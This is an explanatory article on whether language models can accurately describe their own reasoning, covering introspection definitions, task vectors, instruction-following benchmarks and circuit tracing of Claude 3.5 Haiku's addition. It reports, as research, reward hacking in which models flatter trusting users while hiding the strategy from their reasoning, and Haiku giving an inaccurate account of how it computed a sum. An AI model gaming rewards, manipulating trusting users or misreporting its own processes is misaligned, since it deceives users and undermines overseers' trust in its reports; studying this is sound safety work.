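# Can Language Models Report Their Own Reasoning? Prompts In, Self-Descriptions Out

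## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people steer them with written instructions called prompts. Someone who types "answer as a lawyer would" usually gets an answer with a lawyer's vocabulary and caution, so the instruction has changed the computation behind the answer. If that person then asks how the model arrived at its answer, it will give a fluent, orderly account, but the steps it lists may have played no part in the computation.

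Text-to-thought is the ability to turn written input, such as an instruction, into the internal processing it calls for. Thought-to-text is the ability to describe one's own internal processing accurately in words. "Thought" here means whatever the network computes. The pairing comes from a comment on *What LLMs lack*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The commenter thought models were good at text-to-thought and poor at thought-to-text, and suggested two possible causes. The training text may contain too few good examples of thought-to-text, or training may teach a model to answer as an introspecting human would.

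### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, in a design known as the transformer. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + the layer's contribution

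This running sum is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. Each layer also has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run from input to next token. Activations, the numbers computed during a forward pass, change with every input, whereas the weights, which are set during training, stay the same from one conversation to the next.

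The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass. A model can therefore do intermediate work in two places. The first is the activations inside a forward pass, which nobody can see without special tools. The second is the text, where the model can write down steps over many passes and read them back. Reasoning that it writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought. If a model answers a sum at once, there is no written working. If someone then asks how it got the answer, it generates the explanation in new forward passes. Attention gives these passes some access to what the network computed at earlier positions, so the relevant information may still be available, but the explanation doesn't have to be based on it.

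*skepticism about introspection in llms*, a LessWrong essay on the evidence for machine introspection, describes how language models are trained in stages. Developers first adjust the weights until the network predicts existing text well, most of it written by people. The resulting base model continues any text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The model writes several responses to a request, and the developers shift it toward those that seem most helpful or honest. It also attempts problems with checkable answers, such as code and proofs, and training strengthens the lines of thought that led to correct answers. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, often on a small set of examples. Experimenters like it because they can give a model a habit whose origin they know. None of these standard stages involves checking a model's account of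 its own computation against the computation itself.

### What makes a report introspective

An introspective report is an accurate statement by a model about its own state or process, which must have helped cause the statement. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposed a similar definition. One way to test the causal condition is to change the state and see whether the report changes too. The causal condition also excludes some true statements. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is correct, but the model may be repeating a phrase it learned in training without inspecting its own architecture.

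A report can also be right by luck or by inference, as sampling temperature shows. Temperature, T, controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides every token's score by T before turning the scores into probabilities, so a token that scores 2 higher than a rival is e^(2/T) times as likely, or about 55 times at T = 0.5 and 4 times at T = 1.5. The model has no direct access to the value. Comșa and Shanahan set T to 0.5 in Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and asked whether its temperature was high or low. The model answered "relatively low", citing the consistency and focus of its recent responses. (At 1.5, it gave a rambling answer denying that it had such a parameter.) They accept a correct inference of this kind as a minimal example of introspection, since the setting affects the text and the text affects the report.

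In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the test with more prompts and temperatures and found that the answers depended heavily on how the request was worded. When asked to write a crazy sentence at a low temperature, the model often reported a high one. If asking for a dull sentence similarly pushes the answer toward "low", a correct "low" is luck, because the model would have given that answer at any temperature. When the temperature does noticeably affect the text, the model can infer it from the text, but so can any other reader. Song and colleagues also found that models judging the temperature behind their own sentences had no advantage over models judging sentences they hadn't written.

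Those models lacked privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer with access to the same inputs and outputs does not. Song and colleagues want to make privileged access part of the definition of introspection. The two conditions above don't require it, and there is some sense in keeping the two concepts separate, because a report based on the model's own output can still be true and useful. However, such a report tells a user only what a careful reader of the transcript could have told them.

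Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, adds two criteria to accuracy and causal dependence. The first is that the state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written, which disqualifies the temperature case. Once a model has written a sentence or two about itself, that text can influence the rest of the reply, so the cleanest evidence tends to be in the first few words. The second is that the report must come from an internal representation of the state as a state (second-order computation). Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all four criteria.

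Some philosophers think that even a demanding functional definition leaves out something essential to introspection. Zakharova, of the London School of Economics, argues against "lightweight" accounts, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. One of her objections is that genuine introspection needs a persisting subject, and that current models have none. If she is right, the word "introspection" is wrong for these systems, but researchers would still need to find out whether their self-descriptions are accurate and what causes them.

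The question of consciousness can stay open for a similar reason. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) begins with a disagreement about humans, in which some scholars tie introspection closely to consciousness and others consider it an elaborate illusion. Comșa and Shanahan write of "internal states" instead of "mental states" so that their definition does not imply consciousness, and Lindsey leaves subjective experience aside. We can at least imagine introspection without consciousness. For example, *skepticism about introspection in llms* describes a person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses the right answers about their own mental life but has no inner experience of what they are guessing about. The experiments on language models measure the accuracy of such guesses.

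### Confabulation and imitation

Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model produced six lines of verse and then six steps, from brainstorming to revision. According to the last step, it had "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the wording until it felt right. It could not read anything aloud, and it was not a model that works through a chain of thought before answering. A few of the other claims could be true if read charitably (activations that represent features of elephants might count as "thinking about" elephants), but Comșa and Shanahan think the report most likely mimics what human writers say about their work.

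An answer of this kind is an imitated self-description, which states what a human, or a typical AI in the training text, would say about itself. Confabulation is the wider category and covers any plausible self-explanation that does not derive from what happened inside the speaker. The term comes from clinical work. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man with memory impairments after frontal brain damage, who had been married for thirty years but said it was four months. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted. He believed what he said, so he was not lying.

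Bortolotti argues that the fault in confabulation is poor grounding, which usually leads to falsehood, though a person without access to the evidence can still be right by accident. This account suits language models well because it focuses on where an explanation came from. She also requires that the speaker sincerely mean to tell the truth, which is harder to apply to a network, and researchers who describe models as confabulating mostly drop this requirement.

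### What a report can be about

A model's self-reports can be about different things, and each kind needs its own check. A question such as "Is there a word on your mind that the conversation did not put there?" is about a present state. An experimenter who has altered the model's activations knows the right answer in advance. "How did you get that sum?" is about a past process, and to check the answer, someone has to trace the computation that produced the sum. "Do you tend to take risks?" is about a lasting disposition, which lies in the weights and shows only over many choices, so an experimenter has to count how many of those choices are risky.

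A chain of thought is an unusual case because the reasoning is already written out, so a model can describe it accurately just by reading it. It is harder to establish whether the written steps determined the answer or whether something unwritten did.

A model's success at reporting one of these objects is weak evidence that it can report the others. *skepticism about introspection in llms* explains this mechanically. Each attention head extracts particular information from earlier positions, and the heads that serve one kind of self-report may not extract what another kind requires. People seem able to introspect on more or less anything that is conscious. According to the essay, we have no good reason to expect the same breadth in a model, which could have several small, separate abilities or only one.

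### How well people do it

People are the obvious comparison, and the classic evidence on how well they report their own reasoning is discouraging. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many psychological experiments and added several of their own. In the best known of these, they set up what looked like a consumer survey in a store and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. All four pairs were identical, but people favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, no one mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

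Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour from general theories about what causes what, and are right when the theory happens to fit. Another of their studies supports this more directly. They had 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. Readers who had seen the passages still thought the passages had increased the impact, and readers who had not seen them predicted almost exactly the same pattern. Reading the passages gave people no better information about their effect than they could have had by guessing.

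The stockings experiment alone does not settle whether the shoppers confabulated. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had picked situations in which they expected wrong answers (though their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports), and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also allowed that people might do better if alerted beforehand to watch their own thinking. Bortolotti adds other possible readings. A pair's position might have made it look brighter, in which case "I chose the brightest" is a true explanation resting on a false belief. Or shoppers might have taken "why did you choose this?" as a request to justify the choice. She still considers confabulation the most plausible account, and that seems fair.

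A stronger qualification came from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes, or between two films, that differed on nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Stated and estimated weights agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes task had predicted 0.44. Many participants had simplified the task by relying on a single attribute, but excluding them lowered the average correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

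Morris and colleagues then tested for privileged access. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The participants' own reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' estimates did. Participants did less well at identifying the method they had used to combine the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified it fully, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

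These results need not contradict the stocking experiment. A shopper has no reason to notice where an object lies on a table, while a tenant may deliberately weigh rooms against traffic. Morris and colleagues had also told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

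## From text to processing: how well prompts steer a model

The participants in the study by Morris and colleagues had to describe how they made choices. A prompted language model does the reverse, turning words or a few examples into a way of choosing. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can continue with "Yellow", even though the prompt doesn't name the task and the model's weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

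### How a task gets into the activations

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model can condense examples of a task into a single vector. They gave a model examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and copied the vector at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on a new query without examples and replaced the vector at the arrow, in the same layer, with the copy, so any information about the task had to come from the copied vector. Across 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, this kept roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models had with examples. Without the examples or the vector, accuracy was only 10 to 20 per cent.

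A second test put the vector in conflict with the prompt. The examples in the prompt showed the last item of a list being chosen, while the inserted vector came from examples where the first item was chosen. The model gave the first item 78 per cent of the time. Hendel and colleagues also converted some of the vectors into scores over the vocabulary, as a model does at its last layer. For the capitals task, the top ten words included "capital" and "cities", neither of which had appeared in the prompt. So an experimenter with the right tools could read a rough name for the task from the activations.

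In the same year, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced the task information to a small number of attention heads. A vector built from those heads, called a function vector, also triggered the task in ordinary prose that looked nothing like the original examples.

Both studies used examples, whereas most people prompt with instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to prompts such as "Map a country to its capital city". They averaged each head's output over prompts on which the model succeeded, then inserted that average while the model processed an uninformative prompt, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The 20 heads with the largest effects supplied the function vector:

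v(task) = sum over the 20 heads of each head's average output on that task

Adding this instruction vector to the residual stream, with no instruction in the prompt, raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. An instruction and a set of examples for the same task mostly engaged different heads. They shared only 7 of their top 20 heads in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. Instruction vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models, but a vector from a post-trained model could steer a base model. This suggests that base models can already use such a representation, and that post-training mainly improves their ability to build one from an instruction.

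How the vectors form is still unsettled. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that they are linear combinations of the examples in the prompt. Researchers continue to use the method, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) applies it to how models understand negated sentences. But the evidence comes mostly from small tasks, often with one-token answers, so a request to write like a cautious lawyer may not correspond to a single vector.

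### Where instruction following breaks down

The leading models now score close to the maximum on IFEval, a standard test of single requests with checkable requirements such as a minimum word count. IFBench is a harder test of the same kind, with 58 new types of constraint. Ai2, the research institute that created it, reports a top score of 82.9 per cent, for xAI's Grok 4.20.

Models score lower when they must meet several requirements at once. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread one to three format constraints over a conversation and scored only the final response. They kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, so none was impossible. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4 per cent of tasks. The average pass rate across all models was 33.4 per cent with one constraint, 20.5 per cent with two and 12.5 per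 cent with three. Models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those from the last, so forgetting was not the problem.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, went up to twelve constraints. One of her example prompts asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". GPT-5.5, the strongest of her 15 models, fell below 50 per cent at seven constraints, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer. She found that failures were nearly independent of one another, so the chance of meeting all of them is roughly a product:

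P(all k constraints) ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

A model that meets each constraint 90 per cent of the time will therefore meet seven together only 48 per cent of the time. Newer models will probably meet each constraint more often, but their rates multiply in the same way.

An instruction can affect the output even when the model fails in this way. Vasileva also gave partial credit, so writing 48 words when asked for 50 earned about 0.96. Claude 4.6 Opus averaged 77 per cent on this measure but fully met only 56 per cent of constraints. The prompt had therefore often moved the output in the right direction without controlling it exactly. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that models met 90.6 per cent of requirements about content and manner, such as keeping a persona, but only 37.5 per cent of format constraints. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because other language models judged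 most of the content items. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a judge model gave a success rate of 0.657 and a program gave 0.213.

The evidence on whether written reasoning helps is mixed. Xu and colleagues raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3 to 37.6 per cent by switching on its reasoning mode. Vasileva found that planning before writing made no difference to the number of constraints a model could handle, and that self-correction or repeated attempts added only one or two. The results may differ because a model has room to check a draft in a long chain of thought but not in a plan alone.

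The number of instructions a model can follow depends on what they are and how one counts. Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules, and it handled about 37 rules with 95 per cent of replacements correct. In another test that he reviews, the best model included 68 per cent of 500 required words in a business report. Wording matters too. GPT-5's IFEval score fell by 18.3 per cent when it had to solve every one of several close variants of a task to get credit.

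### Telling a model what to think about

These benchmarks all grade the model's output. Lindsey instead examined the activations, using an instruction that should change the model's processing but not its text. Lindsey gave a Claude model a sentence to write and told it to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing the sentence and to write nothing else. The comparison prompt used "don't think about" the word instead.

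To measure the effect, Lindsey needed a vector that stood for the word. He recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then compared this concept vector, c, with the activations, a, at each token of the copied sentence:

cosine similarity = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors for unrelated words served as a baseline.

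Every model represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. The representation tended to spike on particular tokens, in no obvious pattern. Most models still represented the word above baseline when told not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction.

The word appears in both prompts, so its presence alone cannot explain the gap between them. Lindsey also tried passing remarks, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", and found a much smaller gap or none. The model's processing was responding to the instruction, since a positive or negative mention alone did not produce a gap as large.

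In the older Claude 3 models, the representation persisted into the final layer, where it could push the model toward saying the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, it had faded to baseline by that layer, which makes the effect look more like silent thinking. But the concept vector is recorded when the model is about to talk about the word, so the measure may partly pick up a readiness to say it that later layers suppress. Lindsey suspects that the effect uses the same mechanisms as discussing a topic on request, with the instruction marking the word as worth attending to. The gap between the two conditions was also typically larger in the earlier, less capable models, so the experiment provides no evidence that this control improves with general ability. Obeying the instruction also doesn't require introspection, since a network can represent aquariums without representing the fact that it is doing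 so.

### Searching for words that install a behaviour

If a prompt gets a model to behave in a way it wasn't trained to, the prompt also shows that the behaviour can be put into words. A model trained to behave that way might still never produce those words.

Biddulph and Carroll searched for such words in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring used to train it. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, stores the exploit in the weights, where nobody can easily read it. Biddulph and Carroll left the weights unchanged and used a method called GEPA to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. One model attempts the task under the current prompt, and another reads the attempts and their scores and writes a revised prompt. GEPA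 carries revisions that score well into further rounds.

In one of the three settings, simulated users brought the model mistaken or speculative ideas, and the scoring rewarded agreement with users who had a record of trusting AI advice. The optimised prompt explicitly told the model to look through its memory of the user, debunk the suspicions of people who checked facts or consulted professionals, and validate those of people who acted on "blind trust". Models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their chains of thought that they were sorting users this way. In the other two settings, one with misleading hints in multiple-choice questions and one with word puzzles that the model had to critique, the optimised prompts also described the hack more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did.

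This is good evidence that the words exist, but weak evidence that the trained models could not have found them, because Biddulph and Carroll examined what the models wrote while working and did not ask them to describe their strategy. Also, a separate model wrote the prompt, and it could see scores and revise over many rounds. The prompt gives instructions for earning reward, but the trained network may earn its reward in another way.

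Some of what a model learns in training may be hard to put into words. In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, though a better search might have closed the gap. Prompts also don't always work for the reason they appear to. When a language model edited out the main description of a hack, the remaining phrases sometimes still induced it. And if a model already hacks without encouragement, the optimised prompt may not mention hacking, because it only needs to describe what the model would not do anyway.

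### Putting the two abilities on one scale

Models look far better at following instructions than at describing themselves, partly because instruction following is judged by an easier standard. Any internal process that produces the right output counts as following the prompt, while a self-description has to match the process that occurred. Users also rewrite prompts that fail, but they can seldom tell when a self-description has failed. If a model can write a sonnet but can't explain how it computed a sum, that is therefore little evidence about whether it is harder to turn text into processing or processing into text.

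A fairer test would use the same rule in both directions. Suppose the rule is to reverse a list of words and then drop every word that begins with a vowel. An experimenter trains one copy of a model on inputs and correct outputs, without ever stating the rule, until it handles new lists reliably. The trained copy then has to write the rule down, before it sees any test case, so that it cannot slip the answer into its description. The experimenter gives this description to a fresh, untrained copy and counts how often the fresh copy's answers agree with the trained copy's. Other fresh copies get different help:

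| What the fresh copy receives | What its score provides |
|---|---|
| No rule | The floor |
| The experimenter's wording of the rule | How well the model follows the rule from words |
| The trained copy's wording | How well the trained copy states what it learned |
| The wording of an untrained copy that read a sample of the trained copy's inputs and outputs | What an outside observer could have worked out |

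With A for the rate of agreement, the share of the rule that the trained copy managed to convey is:

recovery = (A with trained copy's wording − A with no rule) / (A with experimenter's wording − A with no rule)

If the three rates are 34, 20 and 90 per cent, recovery is (34 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 0.2. The model could follow the rule when a prompt stated it, but the description it wrote after being trained on the rule gave only a fifth of the benefit. The last row of the table tests for privileged access by comparing the trained copy with the observer. If the trained copy does no better, it has shown no special knowledge of itself.

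Agreement with the trained copy is a better measure than correctness, because training may have produced a shortcut that differs from the intended rule on unusual lists, and a model that accurately described its shortcut should get credit for it. The experimenter would also have to ask an untrained copy to guess the rule, since a model can name an obvious one, such as sorting numbers in ascending order, without having learned anything about itself. Narrow training can damage a model's ability to hold a conversation, so the experimenter should also check that the trained copy can still explain a rule it has just read. Experiments that train models on small games and then ask them for the rules already do part of this.

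Even a recovery of 1 would show only that the model can state which outputs go with which inputs. Two networks can compute the same function by different steps, so a fresh copy that follows the description may not use the same steps as the original model. Similarly, a model told to add two numbers by carrying digits will appear to have followed the instruction whenever the sum is right, even if it used another method.

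## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, and how it says it does

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, computes 36 + 59. They also asked the model how it had got the answer. Its explanation matched the method taught in schools, but not the computation they had traced.

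### Tracing a computation

Besides attention heads, most transformer layers contain a block of artificial neurons that processes the vector at each position. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using different units, called features. The training penalised both inaccurate copying and activating many features at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

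To study one prompt, the researchers substitute the features for the neurons, hold attention fixed as it was in the original run, and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce. On that prompt, the substitute network gives exactly the same output as Haiku. It is also much easier to analyse, because the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

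The influences arriving at a feature add up, and the feature becomes active if the total is high enough. The researchers can work backwards from the answer and draw a network of the features and influences that led to it, called an attribution graph. They then remove the less important parts, which cuts the number of features about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They also group similar features by hand.

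The graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because the substitute could reach the same output in a different way. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, usually by setting each one to the negative of its normal value, and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Addition suits this method unusually well because Ameisen and colleagues could record each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly which sums activated it. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they mistakenly thought a feature for "6 + 9" represented "the sum ends in 5".

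### Two routes to 95

The traced prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Early features represent each number's last digit, value and rough size, and the computation then splits into parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a second feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a third for a sum near 92. The researchers' labels describe approximate ranges, so the numbers don't add up exactly. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a moderately precise path that helps narrow the estimate.

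Another path uses only the last digits. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number that ends in 9. That feeds a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5. Haiku has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

The model then combines the two results. The estimate favours numbers in the low-to-mid nineties and the last-digit path favours numbers ending in 5, so both favour 95. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only needs to be accurate to within about five. The tens digit comes from the estimate, so the model doesn't need to carry a digit.

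The features for pairs of digits are necessary because of how a feature adds up its inputs. Suppose a feature received information about the two numbers directly and was meant to detect sums of 5. Because its total input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, it must satisfy

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If the feature is active for both pairs on the left, which add up to 5, it must also be active for at least one of the pairs on the right, which add up to 4 and 6. So it can't single out sums of 5 in one step. The model instead first detects particular pairs, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, and then passes them all to a feature for sums ending in 5.

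The interventions mostly supported this picture. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the researchers warn against giving much weight to the exact numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

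Lindsey and colleagues found that the same 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, Haiku had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

### The model's explanation

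Lindsey and colleagues put the sum to Haiku in a chat and asked for a one-word answer. Haiku replied "95". They then asked for a brief explanation of how it got that, and it answered that it had added the ones (6+9=15), "carried the 1" and added the tens (3+5+1=9). When they traced the "95" in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before, so the chat format doesn't explain the mismatch between Haiku's explanation and its computation.

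| The model's explanation | What the tracing found |
|---|---|
| It added the ones: 6 + 9 = 15 | Partly right. A feature does combine 6 and 9, but it passes on "ends in 5" and not the full 15 |
| It carried the 1 | No carrying step |
| It added the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | No separate sum of the tens digits. The tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum |
| It did these steps in order | The paths run in parallel and combine near the end |
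| It does not mention estimating | An estimate of about 92 is essential to the answer |

The explanation is therefore roughly right about the last digit and wrong about the tens. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model can add but lacks "metacognitive" insight into how it does so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

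### Objections to the inference

Haiku may have interpreted "How did you get that?" as a teacher's question to a pupil, which calls for a method that works, rather than as a request to report its own computation. If so, its answer isn't evidence that it couldn't have described the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues can't rule this out because they report only one wording and one reply. They could have asked explicitly about the computation inside the network, offered several descriptions to choose from, or allowed "I don't know" as an answer. But the reply was in the first person and the past tense, and a user who took it literally would form a false belief about what the model had done.

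Haiku wrote the explanation in later forward passes than the one that produced "95", and it may have worked from the visible text alone, since anyone who knows school arithmetic could write the same steps after seeing "36+59" and "95". Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer but did not report a trace of the words "carried the 1", so it isn't known whether the earlier computation influenced those words. This makes it hard to say why the explanation was wrong. The model may have had no access to information about the earlier computation, or it may have had access and not used it. Anthropic has since identified a J-space, a small set of internal representations that a model is poised to put into words, which may help to separate these possibilities. The delay doesn't make the explanation more accurate, though, and people also explain their choices after making them.

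Without the one-word limit, Haiku could have written out the ones, the carry and the tens before answering, and the same explanation might then have been largely true. There is some evidence that models can use such written steps to compute their answers. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of post-training. Dalton blocked the model's attention to individual statements in its written working and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the fully trained version, blocking statements about carries changed the predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did.

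A more serious problem is that circuit tracing shows only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The features for Haiku left a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, and the graphs don't show why attention moved information where it did. The interventions are also coarse, usually altering many features at once, and the researchers try several layers and report the one with the largest effect.

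These gaps matter more for the claim that Haiku doesn't carry than for the claim that it estimates, because a step missing from an incomplete graph may be one that the method failed to capture. The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying either. If the last digits became 9 and 9, a model that carried would also answer 98, because 9 + 9 is 18 and there is still a 1 to carry. The *Polymer* example has the same weakness. A better test would replace the 6-and-9 feature with one for 6 and 0. A model that carried would then answer 86, while one that relied on an estimate of about 92 would answer 96.

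The stronger evidence is that the features for a sum near 92 stayed active when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. The school method requires adding the ones before finishing the tens, whereas Haiku seems to estimate the sum largely without working out the ones. Haiku might also carry the one by some route that the tracing missed, but its explanation would still leave out the estimate, which helped produce the answer.

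### Other models and later work

Haiku is one small model, and Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, but don't claim that it is common. Later work on other models supports both the tracing method and parts of their account of addition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's own neurons, which avoids the errors of a substitute network. They repeated another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in which the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as identifying the city's state, and altering them changed the model's output. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for each digit position in a range of models, and showed that changing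 one group selectively changed the corresponding digit of the answer.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark give a more geometric account of addition. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm. For the last digit, this is like turning the hand of a dial with ten marks. Adding 6 and 9 turns the hand 6/10 + 9/10 = 1.5 times, so it ends at 5. The dial doesn't record the completed turn, which is the carry in the school method, so the model needs other information about the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues consider this compatible with their findings, because both accounts combine rough and exact information about the same sum.

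Other studies give reason to doubt that language models in general add without carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that carries, sums and individual digits could be read from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's activations in an orderly sequence across the layers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that the carry and the sum of the digits became readable together in Qwen3-4B, at around layer 24. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that models use a shortcut, predicting carries by looking only one digit ahead. This shortcut would be unreliable for 147 + 255, where the tens digits add up to only 9 and the carry into the hundreds depends on a carry from the ones column.

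These studies used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a value from a model's activations. A probe can find a carry even if the model never uses one. For example, when a feature for the ones digits 6 and 9 is active, it implies that those digits add up to more than 9, so a probe might well find a "carry" in Haiku too.

Dalton therefore tested whether changing the carry information in Olmo-3-7B would change the answer. Dalton took pairs of problems with opposite carries into a chosen column and swapped activations between them. A successful swap would change only the digit in that column. One method succeeded in 12.5 per cent of 64 pairs in the fully trained model, and another never did. Dalton notes that the swaps may have targeted the wrong place, or that the information may be spread out in a form they couldn't capture. So it is still unclear whether these models use the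 carry information that probes can detect.

All of this later work concerns how models compute their answers. No published study appears to compare a newer model's explanation of a sum with a trace of how it computed that sum, as was done for Haiku. The tools are available, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. If a newer model carries digits when it adds, the explanation that was wrong for Haiku could be right for that model. To show that the model was reporting its own method, researchers would then need to find a second model that adds differently and check that its explanation differs too.

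## Explaining an answer that a hidden cue produced

Circuit tracing takes special tools and a lot of labour, and the resulting graph may still miss a step. An easier way to know part of the reason for an answer is to supply that part in the prompt. An experimenter asks a model a question, then asks again with an added cue that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The experimenter then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. This method works on any model that accepts a prompt because it doesn't require examining the network's internals.

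*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a simple version of this test, built from forum posts in which people recount a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. It uses 100 posts whose authors most readers had judged to be in the wrong. The test gives a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, each post twice, once with an added sentence that begins "An expert thinks the author is not in the wrong". If the model then excuses the author, an honest account of its verdict should mention the expert, while a rationalisation would justify the verdict using only details from the story.

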